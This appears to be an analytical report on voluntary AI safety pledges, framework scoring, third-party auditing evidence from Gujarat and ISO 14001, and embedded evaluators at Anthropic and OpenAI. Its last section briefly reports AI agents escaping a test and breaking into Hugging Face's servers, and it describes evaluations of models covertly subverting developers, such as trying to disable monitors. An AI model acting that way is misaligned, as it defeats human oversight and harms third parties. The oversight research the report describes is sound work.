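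When SaferAI, a research organisation, completed a study in December 2025, six signatories had still not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks. In July 2026, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none, and outside reviewers were still urging Mistral to publish a full one.

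About 60% of the signatories kept a promise that anyone with a web browser could check. Detection was almost certain, so the other eight must have had very little to lose from being caught. Some may no longer have been building models advanced enough for the promise to matter, but they could have said so publicly.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company could meet the Seoul deadline with a framework that committed it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the SaferAI study, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One criterion is that the company states the maximum risk it will accept, even if in words rather than numbers. A framework got 0% for a practice it didn't mention, 25% for a partial treatment, and 100% for an exemplary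 one. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider".

Anthropic had the highest overall score with 34%, and OpenAI had 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

Ten of the twelve frameworks were reasonably clear about how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model, scoring at least 50% on that criterion. But nine scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody had identified yet, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" without defining them.

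Stelling and colleagues assessed what the frameworks contained, not what companies did, so low scores don't mean that companies broke two thirds or more of their promises. A company could score well by promising an annual outside audit, even if it then hired an incompetent auditor, and a company that was careful in private could score badly because it published little. The researchers also deliberately chose an ambitious benchmark, and they acknowledge that nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their practices.

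Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing framework on each criterion, so companies could improve a lot without inventing anything. But some of the best promises may have been easy to make, because a company that doesn't expect to build a dangerous model gives up little by promising strict rules for one. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score came from a company outside the five that they consider the leading developers.

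SaferAI had helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, with its framework, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this help and publish the reasons for every score so that readers can check for favouritism.

#### Frameworks that became weaker

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study. Google DeepMind's old version had a threshold for models that could substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The new version compared progress with "historical rates" and gave no number. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and let the company justify releasing a model by showing that it added little risk compared with competitors' models.

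In the February 2025 draft of its framework, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In the August version, xAI dropped the testing commitment and wrote only that it "may" notify law enforcement. It also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack abilities.

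Grok 4's release was also one of the few cases where outsiders could compare a company's framework with what it did. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released the model without a model card (a document that describes a model and its test results) and didn't publish one until August.

A company can weaken the wording of a commitment without weakening its practice. It may have learned that a threshold was badly chosen, or simplified a document without changing what its staff do. But Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily distinguish these cases from a company backing away from its commitments if it doesn't explain its changes. The Seoul text requires companies to explain them.

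### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than commitments. The institute campaigns for stronger action on catastrophic AI risk. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. They used public material up to 3 June 2026 and a voluntary survey of the companies.

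Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The experts gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. No company scored above D+ in what the institute calls existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling extremely capable AI.

These results provide little evidence about the effect of pledging. Seven of the nine companies signed the Seoul commitments, all but Alibaba and DeepSeek. Mistral, a signatory, came last, and Alibaba finished above xAI, another signatory. With only two non-signatories, both Chinese, the comparison can't separate the effect of signing from differences in country, size or public attention.

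The grades depend more on opinion than the other scores do. Each expert decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the experts share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. A panel more worried about other risks, such as a few companies controlling the technology, might have produced different rankings.

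Mistral made a similar objection, telling Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. Outsiders can examine such models, and customers can add their own safeguards to them. This is a fair point about some of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no framework. Meta had also released its models' weights, but it published a framework by the deadline.

The following table compares the three sets of scores for companies that appear in at least two of them.

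| Company | Wang and colleagues: White House promises, 2024 | Stelling and colleagues: framework wording, 2025 | Future of Life Institute: overall practice, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | not graded |
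| Cohere | 43% | 8% | not graded |
| xAI | not scored | 16% | F |

Microsoft scored 73% for showing some public evidence for most of the White House promises, and 18% for falling far short of the standards of older industries. The two scores are compatible because they measure different things, but quoting only one can make the company look either responsible or reckless.

All three groups put OpenAI and Anthropic at the top, which is some evidence that these two companies do more than the rest. But all three relied heavily on public documents, so they would also agree if the two were just better at publishing. Some outsiders will need to see more than documents to settle this. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to let evaluators work inside the company.

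### Promises that companies missed, delayed or withdrew

Scores may not show what happened to a particular promise. In each of the three cases that have attracted the most attention, the company disputes or justifies what critics call a failure.

#### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years. Both of the team's leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote publicly that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20%.

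Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. That August he wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the company. This differed from the original promise, which was to give the computing power to one research problem, because safety work across a company could include filtering harmful requests to its products.

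The original promise was hard to check, even though it specified an amount and a period. OpenAI didn't publish how much computing power it had in July 2023, or how it would spread the 20% over the four years. The four years don't end until July 2027, so the company could argue that it still has time. The promise would also matter less as OpenAI's computing power grew. If the company had 100 units in July 2023 and 1,000 two years later, the promised 20 units would be only 2% of the total.

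#### Google's safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It had promised the White House to publish reports with safety test results for significant new models.

A Google executive told *TechCrunch* in early April that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Google published the card before it declared the model generally available in June. But within days of the March release, Google had opened the experimental version to free users of its chatbot, so many people could use the model before outsiders could read about its safety tests.

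In August 2025, *Time* reported that sixty British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. Whether Google broke a promise depends on whether an experimental version counts as a release and how long a company may wait to publish a report, and the text of the commitments doesn't settle either question. Requiring a report by the first day members of the public could use a model would have left little room for dispute.

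#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first framework, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing development of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. *Semafor* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping training while competitors pushed ahead wouldn't help anyone.

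This reasoning is plausible, because if one careful company stops and three careless ones continue, the careless ones will build the most advanced models. But if a company promises to pause only when it has a comfortable lead, the promise applies only when the company has the least to lose by pausing.

The earlier version already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had passed the same threshold, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. The February change went further in the same direction. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy up to v3.4, five of them from 2026.

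Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's long public explanation of the change with the unexplained edits at other companies. Anthropic therefore kept its Seoul promise to explain changes to its framework, but it withdrew a much more important promise. Anyone who checked only whether Anthropic was following its current framework would miss the withdrawal, because that framework no longer contains the promise.

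The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause, and that some companies had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. If each company may relax its pledge when another does, one careless company can loosen the rules for all of them. The experts on the panel described the changes as moving the goalposts. The institute gave Anthropic the best overall grade but still recommended that it reverse its decision.

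### The case that the pledges worked anyway

Defenders of the pledges can point out that safety frameworks, which hardly existed in 2023, have become more common. Three companies had one when the Seoul signatories made their commitments, and twelve had one by the end of 2025.

The timing suggests that the Seoul pledge caused some of this. Companies such as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had worked on AI safety for years, but they published their frameworks within days of the deadline, which is hard to explain as a coincidence. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which hadn't signed, published nothing. At a minimum, the pledge probably made several companies publish earlier.

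Companies might eventually have published frameworks without the Seoul pledge. Frameworks were already spreading before Seoul, and the rules the EU was writing for advanced models gave companies another reason to prepare. Without the pledge, a framework published in February 2025 might still have appeared a year later in response to the EU law.

Seoul therefore achieved a result in the second sense set out at the start. It got some companies to do something they wouldn't have done by then, even though no outside body had the job of enforcing it. This counts against the strong form of the thesis, although what the companies produced was a set of documents that anyone could look for. The scores don't show whether those documents made anyone safer. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks may be more useful for helping companies improve their own risk management than for holding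 them to account. If so, outsiders could be unable to see some of the benefit.

Public scoring may itself put some pressure on companies. Cumming (2025) reported for the institute, in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, that five companies answered its survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies. He has an obvious interest in believing this, and the grades don't show it yet. Of the eight companies in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, one got a higher grade, three got the same grade and four got a lower one. Six months is a short time, though, and experts may grade more strictly as models become more powerful.

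The other argument for the pledges is that they gave lawmakers a draft to work from. Rules in the EU and California now build on companies' frameworks, and lawmakers would have found it harder to require a kind of document that no company had ever written. The companies that made the White House promises had said they would keep those promises until regulations covered the same issues.

But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all written frameworks before Seoul, so lawmakers would have had examples without the pledge. The pledge added evidence that a wider range of companies could do so, including smaller ones such as Cohere and Magic. That evidence would be most useful for a law covering smaller developers, but California's requirement applies only to large ones.

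## Who does the checking, who pays and what they may see

Only someone with access to an AI company can find out how well it protects its model weights or runs its tests. That person may have reasons to keep quiet about a problem, or may never get to see it.

Suppose the depot owner hires an engineer to inspect the forty tanks. The engineer earns $5,000 a year from each of twenty depots, and an owner who gets a bad report can hire someone more lenient next year. The compliance condition now applies to the engineer too. An honest report on a corroded tank costs the engineer $5,000 a year in lost business, while an engineer caught hiding the corrosion would lose their licence and the whole $100,000. Honest reporting makes financial sense if the chance of being caught is at least 5%. But if ten other owners hear about the report and also leave, it costs the engineer $55,000 a year, and the chance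 of being caught has to be at least 55%.

Even a scrupulous engineer can report only on what the owner lets them see. If the owner opens thirty tanks and says the other ten are closed for repairs, the report may be accurate about those thirty but unreliable for the depot as a whole. The owner may also control what the public reads, because a contract can give a company a redaction right, the power to remove material from an outside assessor's report before publication. This power has a legitimate use, since describing a broken lock would help burglars, but readers can't tell whether a missing paragraph described a broken lock or a leaking tank.

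### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' conflicts of interest comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how some factories got their auditors, and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The experiment tested what makes an outside check honest, which also matters for voluntary pledges, although the law already required these audits.

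The ordinary system, which a court had set up in 1996, required highly polluting plants to submit an audit every year. The plant chose and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

The safeguards were good on paper. Audit teams needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and the regulator had to recertify them every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports.

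Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and some people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

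#### What the experiment changed

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, which differed from the ordinary one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor, so the plant didn't.
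- The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.

In the second year the researchers also paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

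Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants audited under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports under each system with independent measurements of the same pollutants.

#### The effect on false reports

The ordinary auditors had been making plants look cleaner than they were. They reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73% were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. The auditors had apparently chosen numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. They seem to have reported figures just under the limit for some very clean plants too, probably because this was cheaper than measuring properly.

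The reform made a large difference. The table combines all the pollutants and is calculated from the estimates that Duflo and colleagues report.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the colleges | 44% | 39% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | about 35% | about 86% |

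The last row is a rough estimate of d, the chance that a check finds a breach, and assumes that auditors never reported a violation that wasn't there. Every plant in the table had an auditor, so p was 1 under both systems, and the reform worked by more than doubling d. Put another way, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the reformed system. The same firms told the truth more often when they had less reason to please the plant, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors.

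The reform didn't eliminate false reporting. Under the reformed system, auditors still reported 39% of particle readings in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14% for the colleges.

#### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured the plants' pollution. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed system. A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution.

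However, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, many of which probably cut their pollution a lot but stayed over the limit.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%. The reform made auditors' reports more truthful in general, but a truthful report was likely to bring such a threat only for plants far over the limit. In terms of the compliance condition, raising d had little effect where L was small.

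The size of the pollution effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the ordinary system influence it heavily. Capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the estimated effect, to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are real, since those plants had long records of violations. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300.

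#### Which change mattered?

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Testing every combination of the four original changes would have meant dividing the plants into sixteen groups of about thirty, too few in each for clear results.

At the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay under the reformed system, reported pollution jumped under that system but not under the ordinary one. This suggests that the accuracy bonus helped, but nobody randomised its timing, so something else may have changed that year. There is weaker evidence that the repeat visits mattered. Under the ordinary system, audit firms reported more accurately when the colleges had recently rechecked one of their clients.

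The changes probably also depended on each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings, or pass some of the money back to the plant. With repeat measurements but no random assignment, plants could still choose auditors known to be lenient. So an AI company that hires its own auditor at a generous fee can't cite Gujarat as evidence that the audit will be honest.

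Copying all of these changes would be difficult under a voluntary pledge. A state regulator could order plants to accept an auditor they hadn't chosen, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* notes that the regulator approved the changes and had a place on the study team. Nobody has that authority over companies that sign a pledge, but the signatories could agree to pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors. I think this would improve a pledge's credibility more than most changes to its wording would.

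AI companies would also be harder to recheck than the plants. Two teams can measure the same wastewater ten days apart and expect similar results, but there is no equally simple way to recheck a judgement about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. An auditor may also need months to understand an AI company. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assigning an auditor for several years at a time may be better in complex settings like financial auditing.

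### Do certified programmes do better?

The Gujarat study compared two versions of an outside check, so it can't show whether an ordinary check is better than none. Researchers have mostly studied that question through voluntary programmes that certify participants or let them monitor themselves. When Responsible Care moved from self-monitoring to certification, studies detected no improvement in emissions or accidents. Findings on ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, are more mixed.

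The International Organization for Standardization, a body of national standards institutes, launched ISO 14001 in 1996. A facility that adopts it must review its environmental practices, make a plan to improve them, decide who is responsible and correct problems. The standard doesn't set pollution limits. A facility may declare that it complies, but the organisation strongly encourages outside certification, which requires an audit every year. In the standard's early years, adopting it and getting the first audit cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

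#### Evidence in favour

In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities subject to clean-air rules, of which 151 had ISO 14001 certificates by the end of 2001. They looked at how many months each facility spent out of compliance in 2000 and 2001. To account for selection effects, they adjusted the comparison for each facility's estimated likelihood of seeking certification, based on factors such as its size, emissions and past violations. They concluded that certification reduced the time a facility spent out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

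This estimate depends heavily on the adjustment. In Potoski and Prakash's averages, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and other facilities 12.5%, a difference of only about four days a year. Regulators also decided who was out of compliance, and the regulators the researchers interviewed saw the certificate as a sign of commitment. If inspectors were more lenient with certified facilities, those facilities' records would have improved even without a change in behaviour.

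Two other studies looked at environmental performance more directly. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied over 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, which covered thousands of American manufacturing facilities, found that ISO 14001 attracted facilities that were already performing well and that they improved further after adopting it. The paper suggests that independent verification may be why ISO 14001 did better than earlier programmes that lacked it.

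#### Evidence against

*ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, cites four other studies that found no relationship between adopting the standard and environmental performance. King and Lenox, who also evaluated Responsible Care, wrote one of the four with Ann Terlaak. Nemati and colleagues suggest that some heavy polluters may get certified to reduce public pressure and inspections, in which case certification might do little to reduce their pollution or might even increase it.

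Another of the four, Darnall and Sides's meta-analysis of earlier studies, also asked whether certification matters. According to Environmental Protection, the studies covered more than 30,000 firms, and firms that took part in voluntary programmes did worse than those that didn't. If ISO 14001 made no difference, the other programmes must account for the poor average. Certification would then be better than self-monitoring, but no better than staying out of voluntary programmes.

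The record is no stronger for labels that certify goods or services as produced in an environmentally friendly way. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* identified 37 relevant studies, of which only 14 used methods likely to give credible results. Six of those 14 found environmental or socioeconomic benefits, and eight did not.

#### Why the results are hard to interpret

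The research is inconclusive partly because most studies examine a single programme, according to *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (2024). A study of ISO 14001 alone can't show what would happen under different rules. Comparing it with the early Responsible Care programme doesn't isolate the effect of auditing, because the two differ in many other ways. ISO 14001 is open to any industry and is better known internationally. It also costs a lot to join, which may put off companies that only want a better reputation.

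The auditors' incentives may also explain some of the disappointing results. Duflo and colleagues include ISO 14001 among the systems in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, as plants did in Gujarat before the reform. If auditors depend on keeping their clients, a study that finds no benefit from certification is weak evidence against outside checks in general. The evidence for this kind of certification seems thin to me, though slightly better than the evidence for self-monitoring.

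### Rana Plaza and the limits of an audit's scope

An honest auditor can miss a danger that lies outside the audit's scope. On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them workers in the garment factories on its upper floors. Auditors had inspected at least two of those factories under a code of conduct that European retailers used for their suppliers. The code dealt mainly with working conditions, and the audits didn't assess whether the building was structurally sound.

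Large cracks had appeared the day before, and an engineer who saw them warned that the building was unsafe. A bank and shops on the lower floors stayed closed the next morning, but factory managers ordered their workers back inside.

Changing how the auditor was paid would not have helped with a hazard like this. An auditor who checked wages, working hours and fire exits could have reported on all of them truthfully. But such an audit would almost certainly not have found a weak column, however often the auditor came, because nobody had asked the auditor to look for one and few social auditors would have known how. Retailers who knew only that a factory had passed could easily have assumed it was safe to work in. The Bangladesh Accord, which brands and unions signed after the collapse, provided for engineers to inspect the buildings.

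An AI audit can have the same gap. If an auditor tests only how a model responds to customers, the report may be favourable even if thieves could copy the model's weights or the company's staff are using a more dangerous, unreleased model.

### What an AI auditor could see and conclude

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that cover an AI company as a whole. Auditors would examine the company's computer systems, hardware and decision-making as well as its models, including those it uses only internally. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

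Audits differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels to mark this difference, so readers can judge how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | Is it possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly information that the company provides | Mainly how a particular system behaves | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
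| 2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company manages risk more broadly | It is a near-term goal for the leading companies |
| 3 | The relevant systems and processes across the company, with fewer assumptions | The same, with more confidence, but without ruling out serious deception | Not yet |
| 4 | Enough to check the remaining important assumptions | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet |

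Suppose a company claims to monitor every model its staff use. In a basic audit, the auditor might test the monitoring on a model the company selects. A more demanding audit could compare the company's list of models with records of its computer chip use, since a model missing from the list would still need chips to run. To rule out deception, the auditor would also need to verify that the chip records were complete.

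Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for companies building advanced AI and level 2 as the next step for the leading ones. Levels 3 and 4 need research and trials first. For now, even a good audit can't rule out that a company has seriously misled its auditor. This matters most for promises that outsiders can't check themselves, such as protecting model weights.

The proposal calls for much broader access than most outside assessors get today. Depending on the level, auditors might examine a model's internal workings, the training process, the company's allocation of computing power and its governance records, and interview its staff. Most outside assessments now use only public information and public products. Companies that give more access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can strongly influence the timing, scope and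 publication of the results.

Audit results can also go out of date if a company changes a model, the software around it or its safeguards soon after the audit. Brundage and colleagues want every conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They would combine occasional thorough reviews with extra ones after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest.

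### Who counts as independent

Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own external auditor. In the *Fortune* article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that the Accord's lack of standards for these auditors, including conflict-of-interest rules, is a critical gap. Two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it checks, or agree on a scope that leaves out the largest risks.

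Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties, published methods and independent review of their work. She runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules for assessors could bring the firm business and keep out competitors. But others with less to gain have made similar points about the Accord's wording.

Desai's remedies might not be enough. Gujarat's ordinary auditors already needed qualifications and a certificate that the regulator could withdraw, and they still missed or concealed about two thirds of violations. Everyone already knew that plants paid their auditors, so disclosing it would have added nothing. Gujarat had nobody who regularly repeated the auditors' work, so of the changes Desai proposes, I expect independent review to matter most, provided the reviewers look at the company as well as the auditor's paperwork.

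Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor, waiting periods before people move between AI companies and audit firms, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies.

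This proposal also involves self-interest, since several of its 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain money or influence if audits became standard. Authorship doesn't mean a person agrees with everything in the proposal.

### The costs of looking inside

Every auditor with access to a company's secrets is another person who could leak them or have them stolen. Giving five more people access to a model's weights adds little risk if two thousand employees already have access, but a lot if only ten do. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that AI tools could summarise material that is too sensitive to share. But if the company controls the tool, the auditor has to trust the company that the summary is accurate,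 when the audit was supposed to remove the need for such trust.

Qualified auditors are scarce. An auditor may need to understand AI testing, computer security and corporate governance, and many of the people with the most relevant experience work for the companies that need auditing. Making former employees wait a long time before they can audit these companies would make them more independent, but it would also keep out some of the best-qualified people. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations could share the work by forming consortia or subcontracting.

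A shortage of auditors would also weaken random assignment. The Gujarat experiment had 42 active audit firms in its first year. If only three firms could audit an advanced AI company, the company would have less reason to fear being randomly assigned an auditor it didn't know, and all three firms might depend on the same few clients. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a concentrated market may have stronger reasons to protect their reputations, but that recent American experience suggests this isn't enough to keep reports reliable.

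Companies that agree to audits also pay for them and spend time on them. If careless rivals don't agree to audits, a voluntary system puts the careful companies at a disadvantage. Desai warns that an expensive process could exclude smaller developers. A company might still benefit overall if customers or insurers rewarded it for passing, but they would need to distinguish a demanding audit from an easy one.

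The most serious harm may be false reassurance. Under Gujarat's ordinary system, about 44% of readings were really over the limit, and so were at least a third of those that auditors reported as within it. A favourable report therefore reduced the chance of a violation only from 44% to about 34%. That is useful to someone who knows how unreliable the reports are, but a regulator who trusted the reports would have inspected fewer of the plants that needed it, and might have done better with no audits at all. Under the reformed system, only about 8% of the readings reported as within the limit were really over it.

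## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff. This is much more access than AI auditors usually get, and it lets evaluators look for evidence directly instead of relying on the documents the company gives them. How much this helps depends on the contracts, which were narrower than the promises, especially at OpenAI.

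### What the companies promised

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his pledge on 12 September, in an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day. He was under some pressure because OpenAI had revealed in July that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman said evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems.

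That phrase could mean many things, since a receptionist and a head of security are both employees. Six days later, an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), gave a more exact standard. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It has five conditions:

- **Independence.** Evaluators control what they write. AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and don't make payment depend on the findings.
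- **Variety.** Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak freely to the company's board. The company can redact material only through a time-limited process, to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
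- **Protection.** The company can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding is secure enough to survive such conclusions.
- **Access.** Evaluators get the same systems, data and offices as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to relevant staff one-on-one.

Some signatories work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Transluce, so they were partly asking for better conditions for themselves. Many others are academics with less to gain.

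The letter would let a company keep a trade secret out of the published report, but not hide it from the evaluator. The only exception to full access is for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The companies wanted more control than this. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can also be relevant to judging a model's risks. For example, a description of a new training method could help a competitor copy it, but it could also help an evaluator work out why a model misbehaves.

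### What the contracts contain

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison makes METR seem more independent than it is, because banks can't choose or dismiss their supervisors.

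Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can publicly challenge the redactions. METR, the only evaluator in the highest tier, has similar publication rights but much broader access. Anthropic was also working on a partnership with Faculty, which is Accenture's AI business, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

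OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, all concerned with whether its models behave as intended and whether its safeguards work:

- **Apollo Research** is assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which it calls subversion. It will test four claims: that training didn't encourage subversion, that demanding tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
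- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It has also preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring of its models.
- **Transluce** is looking for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings, though it will publish some of them.

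Apollo's four claims are unusually easy to test because a clear counterexample would refute any of them. For instance, the third claim would be false if the logs showed a model trying to disable a monitor during internal use.

The table compares the main terms. Apollo has described its conditions in the most detail, so several OpenAI entries apply only to Apollo.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
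| Evaluators | METR, with SecureBio and others on more limited terms | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Staff | Six from METR | Six from Apollo |
| Duration | No end date reported for METR | Four months for Apollo |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's risk assessment teams | Some of the resources researchers use, depending on the assessment |
| Main limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with staff who aren't on an approved list |
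| Payment | METR accepts none | METR accepts none; terms for the others not reported |
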